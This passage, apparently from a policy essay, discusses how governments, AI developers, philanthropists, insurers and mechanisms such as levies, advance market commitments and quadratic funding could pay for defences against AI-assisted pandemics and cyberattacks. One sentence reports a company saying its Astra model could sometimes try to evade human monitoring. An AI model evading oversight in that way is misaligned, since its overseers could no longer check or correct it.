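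Later research casts doubt on the idea that voters don't care about prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention first, against 20% for relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, even though each governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for the spending. In real elections, voters approved nine of eleven state referendums on disaster prevention, or 82%, compared with about 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. This sample is small, however, and some of the votes came soon after a disaster.

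Both sets of results can be right, because the survey told people exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters notice a relief payment and may never hear about a new flood barrier. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and they cite evidence that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than about preparedness. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* also found that the American public was equally interested in relief and preparedness.

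People may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in southern Malawi, where it floods almost every year, to choose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates. Respondents rewarded attempts at relief more than attempts at preparedness, but valued the two about equally when they learned that an attempt had worked. People who repeatedly saw preparedness succeed also seemed to become more willing to reward it.

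*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a mathematical model to show that even fully rational voters may keep re-electing politicians who spend too little on prevention. In the model, a corrupt politician can profit from prevention projects, and voters cannot tell whether the danger justifies the cost, so spending on prevention looks suspicious. The evidence for this explanation is weak so far. Hartmann found no sign that fear of corruption explained the Malawian results, and the Americans in the 2021 survey did not find corruption a compelling reason to prefer relief over prevention.

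### When nothing happens

Suppose the chance of a devastating engineered outbreak is 2% a year, and a programme of sensors and air filters would cut it to 1%. The chance of getting through a four-year term with no outbreak is then 92% without the programme and 96% with it, so a minister will probably see no outbreak whether they fund the programme or cancel it. Over twenty years the figures are 67% and 82%, so a country could go that long without the programme, see no outbreak, and reasonably conclude that it had never needed one.

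Malawian voters can learn which flood defences work because they see a flood almost every year. A hospital that blocks fraudulent emails every week can learn the same way. Governments should therefore find it easier to justify spending on everyday cybersecurity than on protection from a rare pandemic, even if the pandemic would do far more harm.

Protection can also lose support because it works, as happens with vaccines once a disease becomes rare. Dinerstein calls this the prevention paradox and thinks it is one reason American measles cases have risen from 285 in 2024 to 2,283, although he also mentions political objections to vaccines.

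### Too many people who have to agree

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that resilience is unpopular with policymakers because it needs polycentric governance, in which many separate bodies must coordinate their decisions. The United States has added so many procedures and veto points over several decades that this has become very difficult. Restricting AI models looks easier, because a president can do much of it alone and most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Even transparency rules and audits, which people on both sides of the AI debate support, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote the essay.

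A plan is less likely to succeed when more bodies have to act. Suppose a plan for clean air in schools needs action from eight of them, from Congress down to the school board, and each has a 90% chance of doing its part on time. If the chances are independent and any one failure is enough to make the plan fail, it succeeds only 43% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic for defences that work separately, since one school district can install filters even if its neighbour hasn't. It better describes a warning system, which needs people to collect the samples, people to sequence them and someone with the authority to respond.

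The American water sector, where three states and two industry groups stopped the EPA's cybersecurity rule in court, provides good evidence for this explanation. But the explanation can't be complete, because the same government can move very fast when hardly anyone wants to use a veto, as it did in the winter of 2001.

### What the anthrax letters paid for

Many people who work on these defences expect a disaster to serve as a warning and prompt governments to fund them. The anthrax letters of September and October 2001 are the best test of this. Somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The letters came straight after the attacks of 11 September, so nobody can fully separate their effects from those of the attacks.

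The money certainly arrived. On 10 January 2002 President George W. Bush signed a bioterrorism appropriation of $2.9 billion. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, $1.1 billion of it was for preparedness, disease surveillance, better-connected networks and extra hospital capacity. The Bioterrorism Act followed later that year, and *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19* describes the votes for it as nearly unanimous. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, added up what the departments spent on preventing biological attacks and defending against them:

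| Fiscal year | Health and Human Services | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $324 million | $734 million |
| 2002 | $2,980 million | $1,046 million |
| 2003 | $4,035 million | $1,053 million |
| 2004 | $3,704 million | $1,246 million |

The health department's budget for this work grew more than twelvefold in two years. President Bill Clinton had already pushed for a national stockpile of medicines in 1998, reportedly after reading a novel about bioterrorism. A frightening story can therefore lead a government to start a programme without a real attack, though a much smaller one.

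Most of the money also lasted. The Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush’s FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* reports that federal biodefence funding stayed between $5 billion and $7 billion a year from 2002, not counting a separate fund for buying medicines. Sell and Watson (2013) put the 2014 budget at $6.69 billion. The two counts may define biodefence differently, but funding clearly did not collapse. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, credit Bush, Barack Obama and leaders of both parties in Congress for this.

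The parts that depended on local staff did worse. Round-the-clock staffing is harder to maintain through a bad budget year than a stockpile of vaccine. *Giants on Clay Feet* describes a "brief surge" in spending at state and local laboratories, which bought equipment, hired people and began offering round-the-clock service. The CDC's main preparedness grant to the states then fell from over $900 million in 2002 to about $735 million in 2023, or by about half after inflation.

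It is harder to say whether the money went to general defences or only to the last threat. Sell and Watson found that 88% of the 2014 budget was for programmes with wider aims, such as science, healthcare and ordinary public health, and only 12% was for biodefence alone. This supports the warning-disaster theory, because an attack with one bacterium helped to pay for work on many diseases. But a programme with wider aims can still spend its money on defences against a single threat.

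Purchases of medicines were much narrower. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes federal contracts worth more than $2 billion, mainly for products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiological, nuclear or chemical attacks. For much of the 2010s, nearly half the national stockpile's budget went on anthrax vaccine. Under one contract, the government paid $911 million for 29.4 million doses. In 2021 House Democrats investigating the manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, said it had raised the price by 800% since 1998.

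Meanwhile the stockpile ran short of masks, which work against almost any airborne germ. The government handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from it during the 2009 flu pandemic and did not replace most of them. When COVID-19 reached the United States, about 12 million were left.

Fear of another anthrax attack explains part of this difference, and Olson's theory of groups probably explains another part. The vaccine's only manufacturer had a lot to gain from each contract, so it had good reason to lobby. Millions of people would have gained a little from a better supply of masks, but hardly any of them knew that the stockpile existed. After an AI-assisted attack on a water plant, we might expect generous funding for whatever would have stopped that attack, especially if one company sells it, and much less for improving the air in schools.

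### After COVID-19

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress provided about $4.6 trillion in response. Much of this was relief, including payments to households and loans to businesses, as Healy and Malhotra's results would suggest. Some of it built general defences. The CDC began monitoring sewage in 2020, and schools could spend part of their $190 billion on ventilation. But this emergency funding was temporary. Schools had to commit the last of theirs by September 2024, so it cannot pay for new filters next year.

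In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, early warning and other preparations for the next pandemic. In 2022 it asked for $88.2 billion over five years, about 2% of what Congress had provided for Covid-19. Congress funded neither plan. In a 2023 deal over the federal debt limit, Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent pandemic money. In March 2025 the health department moved to cancel about $11.4 billion in grants, mostly to state and local health departments, though courts blocked some of the cancellations.

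The anthrax letters killed five people and led to more than a decade of steady funding, while COVID-19 killed over a million and did not. The number of deaths is evidently a poor guide to what a government will pay for afterwards. Because the letters were the work of a human attacker, biodefence became a matter of national security that both parties could support. COVID-19 divided the parties over masks, vaccines and the powers of health officials. A future AI-assisted outbreak could produce either response, depending partly on whether investigators can show that somebody caused it.

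### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

Donald Trump's administration proposed large cuts for fiscal year 2026. They would have affected BARDA, which pays companies to develop medicines and vaccines for health emergencies, and Project BioShield, which buys the finished products. Congress rejected most of them:

| | Administration's proposal for 2026 | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | Cut by $361 million, or about 36% | Slight increase |
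| Project BioShield | Cut by $100 million | Slight increase |
| CDC | Cut by about half | No such cut |

Elected politicians protected these programmes without a fresh disaster to prompt them, which counts in their favour. But they were defending what already existed, and a flat budget leaves coverage roughly where it was. An agency that may lose a third of its money each spring will also find it hard to sign long contracts or keep good staff.

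Congress also can't protect every project within a budget. In August 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cancelled 22 of BARDA's mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million. He said these vaccines protect poorly against infections such as flu and COVID-19, and the department would fund other kinds. Scientists can redesign an mRNA vaccine within days of seeing a new virus's genome, so the decision cut funding for one of the more general defences.

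For 2027, the administration again wants a much smaller CDC and cuts at CISA. A House committee has approved funds for Biothreat Radar, but its vote releases no money until both chambers agree on a bill.

### Two dangers that people paid for in advance

Governments and companies sometimes act before anything has gone wrong. In the 1990s, many computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans spent about $100 billion on repairs. The federal government's share was over $8 billion, and in 1998 Congress approved more than $3 billion in emergency funds for the work.

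Several things made the Y2K repairs unusually easy to fund. Everyone knew the deadline, and nobody could postpone it. A bank whose computers failed would lose its own business, so the repair was mostly a private good. Engineers could also set a computer's clock forward and watch the program fail, which gave managers the proof that prevention usually lacks. Regulators helped by inspecting banks and requiring listed companies to report their progress to investors.

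Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They pointed out that some countries had spent far less and also had few failures. This was a reasonable objection, although those countries often had fewer computers and could use repaired versions of American software. Even in this favourable case, success left people unsure whether the money had been well spent.

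Asteroid tracking is closer to a pure public good. After fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, Congress pressed NASA to look for objects that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. It finished only a few years late, on a budget of a few million dollars a year. In 2022 it crashed a spacecraft into the asteroid Dimorphos to test whether it could change an asteroid's course. The test worked, and cost about $325 million. As Dinerstein says, American taxpayers paid for it, but the whole world stands to benefit.

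One agency could do this work by itself, its progress was easy to measure, and the cost was so low that the United States had reason to pay even if it counted only American lives. In 2005 Congress set NASA a harder goal, to find 90% of the objects more than 140 metres wide by 2020, and NASA has still found fewer than half. Warning disasters matter here too, since the tracking budget roughly doubled after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than a thousand people.

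Hardening a water plant has some of the same advantages. An engineer can break into a test copy of the controls and show the council what would happen. But there is no known date by which the work must be done. Toner's adaptation buffer might supply a rough one, if forecasters could credibly say that models with a certain hacking ability would be free to download within a year. A regulator could then set a deadline for changing passwords and disconnecting pumps from the internet. Clean air would be harder to fund this way, because even with a deadline, a building's owner would bear only a small part of the loss from a pandemic.

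### When the benefits cross borders

Countries can free-ride on each other as the ten cities did, unless one of them is large enough to act like Olson's metropolis. If a laboratory network costs 100 and would save the world 1,000, a country that expects to suffer 2% of the world's losses would gain only 20, but one that expects to suffer 25% would gain 250 and might pay for the whole network. Asteroid tracking fits this pattern quite well.

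National self-interest helps to explain why smallpox was eradicated. The campaign ran from 1967 until the last natural cases in the late 1970s and cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from foreign donors. The United States had no smallpox by then, but it was still spending about $150 million a year on vaccinations and border checks to keep the disease out. Two years of those savings would have paid for the entire campaign. Unlike eradication, however, monitoring for new viruses has to continue indefinitely.

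Pandemic preparedness is partly a weakest-link good, since a virus can spread unnoticed from whichever country has the weakest laboratories. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for laboratories elsewhere. In 2022 they set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to give poorer countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. That year the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed about $31 billion a year worldwide, including $10.5 billion in new international funding.

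By the end of 2024 donors had pledged about $3 billion to the fund. If they paid all of it within three years, it would cover less than a tenth of the international gap. The comparison is a little unfair, because development banks and national aid programmes also pay for this kind of work, and the fund's grants are meant to attract other money. But the fund also missed its own goal for 2024, raising just under half of the $2 billion it sought in new pledges.

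In Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, its chief executive, Sania Nishtar, argues that the emergency vaccine stockpiles Gavi manages for poorer countries are global public goods, yet they depend on aid budgets that donors are cutting to pay for conventional defence. She wants governments to recognise two kinds of aid, one for reducing poverty and one for global public goods, with steady funding for both. She also wants large sums ready for an emergency. Gavi's First Response Fund helped get mpox vaccines to Africa quickly, but an engineered pandemic would need far more money, and she suggests that development banks could help provide it.

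Nishtar has an obvious interest in the outcome. In June 2025 donors promised Gavi a little over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it had asked for, and Kennedy announced that the United States would stop contributing. But her economic argument is sound. A government that pays for disease detection abroad is partly buying protection for its own citizens, so it makes little sense for that spending to compete with famine relief. A separate budget would not stop free-riding, though, because each government could still leave the others to fund it.

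A binding agreement might fill the gap if it set each country's contribution. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but Gavi reports that they are still negotiating the details, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. NATO's members went further on paper in 2025, when they agreed to spend 5% of their national income on defence and security by 2035. Up to 1.5% can go on infrastructure, networks and civil preparedness. Across the alliance, 1.5% is several hundred billion dollars a year, many times the gap in pandemic funding. However, members have a lot of freedom over what they count, and Italian politicians have suggested including a bridge to Sicily.

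## Who else could pay, and by what arrangements

AI companies are the obvious alternative to governments. They have money, and an AI-assisted disaster could bring strict regulation and frighten off their customers. There are also only a few large developers, so each would get a good share of the benefit from preventing such a disaster, like the metropolis among the ten cities. Some have started to contribute, but mostly by offering free use of their own models.

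### What AI developers have given so far

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use AI to detect outbreaks sooner and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government is contributing £100 million. OpenAI has pledged £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that neither company is contributing cash.

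Credits can cover computing work, such as searching sequencing data or designing antibodies, but not sewage samples or technicians. The money for those will have to come from the government or from the philanthropists it hopes to attract. If supplying £1 of credit costs the companies 40p, the full £200 million would cost them £80 million, and any credits the lab doesn't use would cost them nothing.

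Other contributions are similar. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners, on the grounds that advanced AI should favour defenders. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind has built more than 15 partnerships on biological threats in a year. The cash sums are much smaller. Scientific American reports that OpenAI committed $1 million in total to a group of grants whose recipients include the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters.

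The companies also have commercial motives. Scientists who learn to work with one company's model may later pay for it, and helping defenders makes it easier for a company to release a more dangerous product. OpenAI announced its $1 billion in help for cyberdefence on the day it unveiled Astra, a model it said could sometimes try to evade human monitoring, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI commits $1B to AI cyberdefense program for frontline defenders*. The help may still be valuable, but a company with these motives will prefer defences that use its models over those that use filters.

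OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says of such threats that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own", in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. He is right, but each of the ten city councils could also say that it cannot provide the sewage network alone.

### The OpenAI Foundation's billions

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is a more promising source of cash. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the foundation's plans for resilience, which include early detection of outbreaks, indoor air cleaning and help for organisations that cannot afford good cybersecurity. These are very close to the defences in the scenario.

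The OpenAI Foundation has pledged far more than it has spent so far. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) gives the figure for 2024, and TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* gives the figures for 2025 and for the eight months to December 2026.

| Stage | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged for the years ahead | $25 billion | Resilience and curing diseases |
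| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes |
| Paid out of that | Hundreds of millions of dollars | All programmes |
| Resilience grants in preparation in 2026 | Over $130 million | Biology, cybersecurity, safer models and young people |
| Granted in 2025 | About $41 million | More than 200 organisations |
| Paid in 2024 | About $7.6 million | All grants |

The $130 million is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. At October's exchange rate and Hay and colleagues' cost estimates, it would buy air filters for less than two-thirds of England's care homes and run them for five years. Some of the money does reach working defences, including $17.2 million for SecureBio's sewage network. But on 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's homepage still listed Zaremba's essay as its latest news on resilience, so outsiders couldn't easily tell who else would get funding.

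The foundation could afford much more. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports its holdings at the end of 2025. Spending 1% of that each year would provide $1.67 billion, nearly 17 times what the Institute for Progress wants for a federal sequencing system. But the foundation's wealth depends on one company's share price, and a serious accident with an OpenAI model could lower that price just when hospitals and utilities needed help.

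### Depending on a few donors

Philanthropists already fund public goods that nobody else will. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million from the OpenAI Foundation for scientific datasets, partly because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. SecureBio's sewage network likewise depends on Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

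Work on clean air also has few donors. Coefficient Giving has supported Blueprint Biosecurity, the non-profit that produced the main research plan for far-UVC. In 2023 a fund set up by Buterin gave the University of California San Diego $15 million for research on airborne disease. Other foundations give smaller sums, often for related research. The Hewlett Foundation, for example, has granted $3.4 million to study whether AI models' test scores reflect what they can do in real biology laboratories, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*.

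A small group of donors can decide quickly and fund ideas too strange for a government, but the work may stop if one of them runs out of money. The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, with pandemic prevention among its priorities. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, some grantees never received their money, and others faced demands to return it.

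If a sewage-monitoring network lost a donor who paid for four-fifths of its sequencing, it would detect an outbreak only after infections had doubled another 2.3 times. If infections doubled every three days, the delay would be a week.

Many of the new donors will also have earned their money in the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. If AI shares crashed, many of these donors would lose money at the same time, so adding more of them would protect a network less than it seems to.

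The defences may lack people as well as money. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that defences against engineered pathogens exist but there are no teams to deploy them. A donor can pay to train people, but this can weaken a government's reason to contribute, as in Varian's model. The donor could reduce this problem by offering to match public money instead of paying the whole bill.

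### Start-ups waiting for a customer

Investors have begun to fund companies that defend against biological threats. Valthos, which makes software to identify such threats and update treatments for them, announced $30 million in funding in October 2025 from backers including OpenAI's start-up fund. Red Queen Bio, which uses AI to design antibody drugs, has raised $36 million, including a $15 million round led by OpenAI. Under30CEO's *OpenAI Backs a $36M Biosecurity Bet* says the company's customers are governments and health systems.

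A sceptic would say that such companies won't find those customers until there is a disaster, because a government has little reason to buy a treatment for a virus that doesn't exist yet. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year and has a 5% chance each year of an outbreak that wins it a $300 million contract. Its expected income is $15 million a year, which is more than it spends. But if it starts with $36 million, it runs out of money after 3.6 years, and the chance of an outbreak by then is only about 17%. An investor with many unrelated companies might accept that risk, but a country that relies on this company would probably find that it had closed before the outbreak.

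The investor also has to worry about the price. In an emergency, a government may refuse to pay $300 million for a drug that costs little to make, and voters would probably support the refusal.

Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotech company that helped build the CDC's airport programme, shows how demand can rise and fall. Its biosecurity business earned about $334 million in 2022, largely from Covid testing, and about $53 million in 2024. The sceptic's argument doesn't apply to every company, though. Emergent sold anthrax vaccine to the US stockpile for years without another attack, although the 2001 letters created most of that market. Valthos and Red Queen Bio could also sell software or drug design to pharmaceutical companies for everyday work. This would keep them in business but give them a reason to work on whatever those customers wanted.

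### Insurers and passengers

An insurer that covers losses from cyberattacks has a direct reason to prevent them. Cyber insurance premiums came to roughly $15 billion worldwide in 2024. Insurers often refuse cover to companies that lack offline backups or a second login check. This works for precautions inside a customer's own business but badly for shared software, because one insurer's spending also saves money for its rivals. Suppose a $1 million repair to an open-source library would save insurers a total of $5 million in claims. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save only $500,000, so it wouldn't pay for the repair.

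Insurers also try to avoid covering the largest losses, because a virus or worm can produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some catastrophic attacks by states, and many property insurers added exclusions for infectious disease after Covid-19. An insurer gains little from preventing a disaster that its policies exclude.

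Users can pay directly where a business already collects money from them. American airlines add a $5.60 security fee to each one-way trip, a charge Congress introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Institute for Progress estimates that a system of nasal swabs at 20 airports would cost $44 million. More than 100 million people fly into the United States from abroad each year, so a fee of less than 50 cents each would cover it, and no passenger could avoid paying. Congress has diverted part of the existing security fee to reduce the federal deficit, so a new fee would need a legal guarantee that the money went to sequencing. Sequencing at airports also wouldn't help much with an outbreak that began in a town far from one.

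### Mandates and the Cyber Resilience Act

A mandate deals with free-riding by making everyone contribute. In the earlier example, a second air cleaner would cost an office 100 and be worth 60 to the office and 100 to people outside. A building rule could make the office buy it, leaving the office 40 worse off but everyone together, including the office, 60 better off. A subsidy of 40 would also get the office to buy it, but taxpayers would bear the loss instead. The mandate looks cheaper to a finance minister, but owners have more reason to fight it.

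The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a mandate on manufacturers of software and connected devices. It came into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also design new products to be secure and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

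The law corrects an externality in which manufacturers have saved money on security while their customers paid for the break-ins. It also stops careless manufacturers from undercutting careful ones. The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that fewer incidents would save companies €180 to €290 billion a year. The Commission was forecasting the effects of its own proposal, but compliance costs would have to be several times higher to exceed the estimated savings.

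The Act reduces free-riding on open-source software but doesn't end it. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component will have to tell the maintainers and share any fix it has written, but it won't have to pay them to review the fix. Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and no fines. This is sensible, since a fine could end a project with one part-time maintainer, but the shortage of reviewers remains.

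Products on sale before December 2027 will also be exempt from most of the new duties unless the manufacturer substantially changes them. An old pump controller could stay in use for another twenty years. The manufacturer of a new product has to supply updates, but even then it can't be sure that a water company will install them.

### Liability and its limits

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm without a regulator having to specify how. The company compares the cost of a precaution with the damages it would otherwise expect to pay:

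cost of precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × damages

Courts can collect from a company only what it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 billion could spend $5 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $100 million to society. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution is worth only $1 million to its owners, and they won't buy it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

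A developer's liability would also be hard to prove. Investigators may never learn which model helped someone make a virus, and the developer can argue that the attacker would have managed with another one. Buterin's proposal to hold equipment owners liable avoids part of this problem, because investigators can often identify the machine that carried out an attack, but it doesn't help when someone uses a model only for advice.

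The EU has also updated its general law on defective products. For products sold from 9 December 2026, people can claim compensation for harm caused by faulty software, including harm from missing security updates. Only individuals can claim, so a hospital that loses a month's income has to rely on its contract with the supplier. Compensation also comes only after the damage, so the threat of liability might lead a software company to hire more testers, but it would not give a school money for filters before an outbreak.

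### Compulsory insurance

A government can reduce the judgment-proof problem by requiring companies to insure against harm to others. American nuclear power is the usual example. Each plant's operator must buy $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Federal law caps the industry's liability at roughly this amount.

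Insurers can charge careless operators more, and the shared second layer of insurance gives each operator a reason to watch the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect plants. A similar insurance scheme for AI developers would lead rivals to supervise one another to some extent, because each would pay for a disaster that another caused.

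Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power, however. Nuclear insurers know where the reactors are, but AI insurers may not be able to tell whose model an attacker used. They also have few past claims to help them set a price. A foreign group that publishes an open-weight model could stay outside the scheme. And $16 billion would cover only a small part of the cost of a pandemic like Covid-19, for which the US Congress alone provided $4.6 trillion.

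### Should AI developers have to pay?

A levy would raise money before anything went wrong. In April 2025 Britain replaced voluntary donations from gambling companies with a compulsory levy of 0.1% to 1.1% of what they win from customers, to pay for research, prevention and treatment. Some companies had donated very little. A levy on AI developers would likewise stop any one company from leaving the others to pay, and a government could collect cash instead of credits. A 1% levy on the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024 would have raised $339 million.

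There are several good objections to a levy on AI companies. Developers don't release viruses or break into hospitals, and most of their customers do useful work. A levy would make AI slightly more expensive for those customers, including people who use it to find flaws and design vaccines. Clean air and secure water plants also protect against natural diseases and ordinary criminals, so it would be unfair to charge AI companies the full cost.

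A levy could also fall on the wrong developers. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has revenue to tax, but it can also refuse dangerous requests and ban suspicious users. A group that gives away an open-weight model can do neither after release, and may have no revenue. A high enough levy might even push developers towards open-weight models.

In reply to the first objections, a levy doesn't have to imply blame. If a product raises a risk for people who never agreed to it, charging for that risk brings the product's price closer to its full cost. The government can also limit the charge to the added risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is 2% without AI and 3% with it. If air filters prevent the same share of natural and AI-assisted pandemics, developers could pay a third of the filters' cost and taxpayers the rest. Nobody knows the real percentages, so any split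 would be partly a political bargain, including one in which developers pay nothing.

The open-weight problem is harder to solve. A government could base the levy on large-scale computing instead of revenue, since developers of open-weight models need computing too, but it couldn't collect from a developer that trained its model abroad. This seems to be a reason to keep the levy low and use general taxes as well, rather than to drop the levy. A flat levy also wouldn't reward safer behaviour, so it would work best alongside liability.

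### Guaranteed sales and prizes

Companies may not develop a defence if they fear that buyers will be too poor to pay for it or will force down the price once the factory is built. In an advance market commitment, funders address both fears by promising in advance to pay for a product that meets set requirements.

The best-known case is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for a scheme that began in 2009. Manufacturers had to offer doses to poorer countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, the fund paid each manufacturer an extra $3.50 per dose until its share of the money ran out.

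The target was 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million doses a year could claim 15% of the fund, or $225 million. This subsidy would raise the price it received for its first 64 million doses to $7 each. It would receive at most $3.50 for each of the other 236 million, so its total income over ten years could reach $1.275 billion. The subsidy gave a company a quick return on its factory, and the price limit protected buyers afterwards.

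In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder report that manufacturers had developed three vaccines under the scheme and that more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already well advanced when the scheme began, so its results are better evidence that guaranteed sales get factories built than that they lead to inventions. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières argued that the manufacturers were paid too much and that the price stayed too high.

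Funders could make a similar promise for far-UVC. For example, they could pay manufacturers an extra $200 for each of the first million lamps sold of a type that had prevented infections in an independent trial. They would spend up to $200 million, but nothing if no lamp passed the trial. But Gavi bought the pneumococcal vaccine, and clinics already had nurses to inject it. Schools have no equivalent of Gavi for lamps, so someone would still have to persuade them to buy the lamps and pay an electrician to install them.

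Prizes are simpler. The funder describes a problem and pays whoever solves it, so it doesn't have to guess the winner. Prizes suit best-shot goods, where one good solution is enough, such as the patching tools from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. But a prize is paid only once, so it does little for a defence that needs money every year. Competitors also pay their costs before they know whether they will win, which puts off small teams unless the organiser funds them too, as DARPA did.

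### Quadratic and retroactive funding

Buterin, the economist Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018 as a way to find out how much people value a public good. People give money to the projects they like, and a matching fund adds more according to a formula. If the contributions are c₁ to cₙ, the project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives (100 × √1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it receives (√100)² = $100. The formula favours broad support:

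| Who gives | Contributions | Project receives | Matching fund adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 10 people give $10 each | $100 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 100 people give $1 each | $100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |

The square roots are there to reproduce Samuelson's rule. Let S be the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from person i raises the project's total by S/√cᵢ dollars. She keeps giving until that is worth a dollar to her, so if MBᵢ is her benefit from each extra dollar the project receives,

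MBᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, which gives MBᵢ = √cᵢ/S

Adding this up over everyone gives S/S = 1, so the combined benefit of the last dollar is one dollar, as Samuelson's rule requires. People who follow only their own interests then fund the right amount, provided they know what the project is worth to them and don't count the cost of the matching fund.

Somebody has to fill that fund. If each of the ten cities gave 1 to the sewage network, the formula would produce (10 × √1)² = 100, enough for the first laboratory. The cities would pay 10 and the fund 90. With 100 equal contributors, the fund would pay 99%. Quadratic funding is therefore a good way to choose between projects once a government or donor has provided the money, but it doesn't replace that money. Real schemes have a limited fund, so they reduce every project's match to fit.

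Quadratic funding is also easy to cheat. Someone who secretly owned a project could open 100 accounts, give the project $1 from each and receive $10,000, a profit of $9,900. Checking identities makes this harder, but 100 real people could still agree to give $1 each to a useless project and share the proceeds. Gitcoin, which has run many rounds of it for open-source software, has had to look for both kinds of fraud. Even honest contributors may prefer a project they have heard of to an obscure library that their bank depends on.

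Buterin has since promoted "deep funding", which tries to pass money down to such libraries. AI models estimate how much credit each piece of software deserves for the programs built on it, and human jurors check a sample of the estimates. The models whose estimates best match the jurors' judgments determine how the money is divided. This could help maintainers whom donors overlook, but here too someone has to provide the money.

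Retroactive funding rewards projects after they have proved useful, because people find it easier to agree on what has helped than on what will help. Optimism, a company and foundation that develop software for the Ethereum network, used this method in January 2024 to give about 500 projects cryptocurrency then worth roughly $100 million. Developers need money before the reward arrives, but investors could lend it to them if they trusted the funder to pay later.

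Paying for results suits a software patch better than a network that monitors sewage for dangerous viruses. Maintainers can show that a patch removed a flaw from thousands of programs, while a good network may go ten years without finding a dangerous virus. A funder could still test the network by secretly adding harmless engineered sequences to sewage and paying if the laboratory found them. SecureBio passed an unplanned test of this kind when it found a virus used in vaccine research.

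### Which arrangement suits which defence

| Defence | Arrangements that fit | What they leave unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Virus sequencing | Long public contract, funded by a levy or passenger fee | Surveillance in poorer countries, and the response to a warning |
| New vaccines and treatments | Advance market commitment, with prizes for early designs | Staff and clinics to deliver them |
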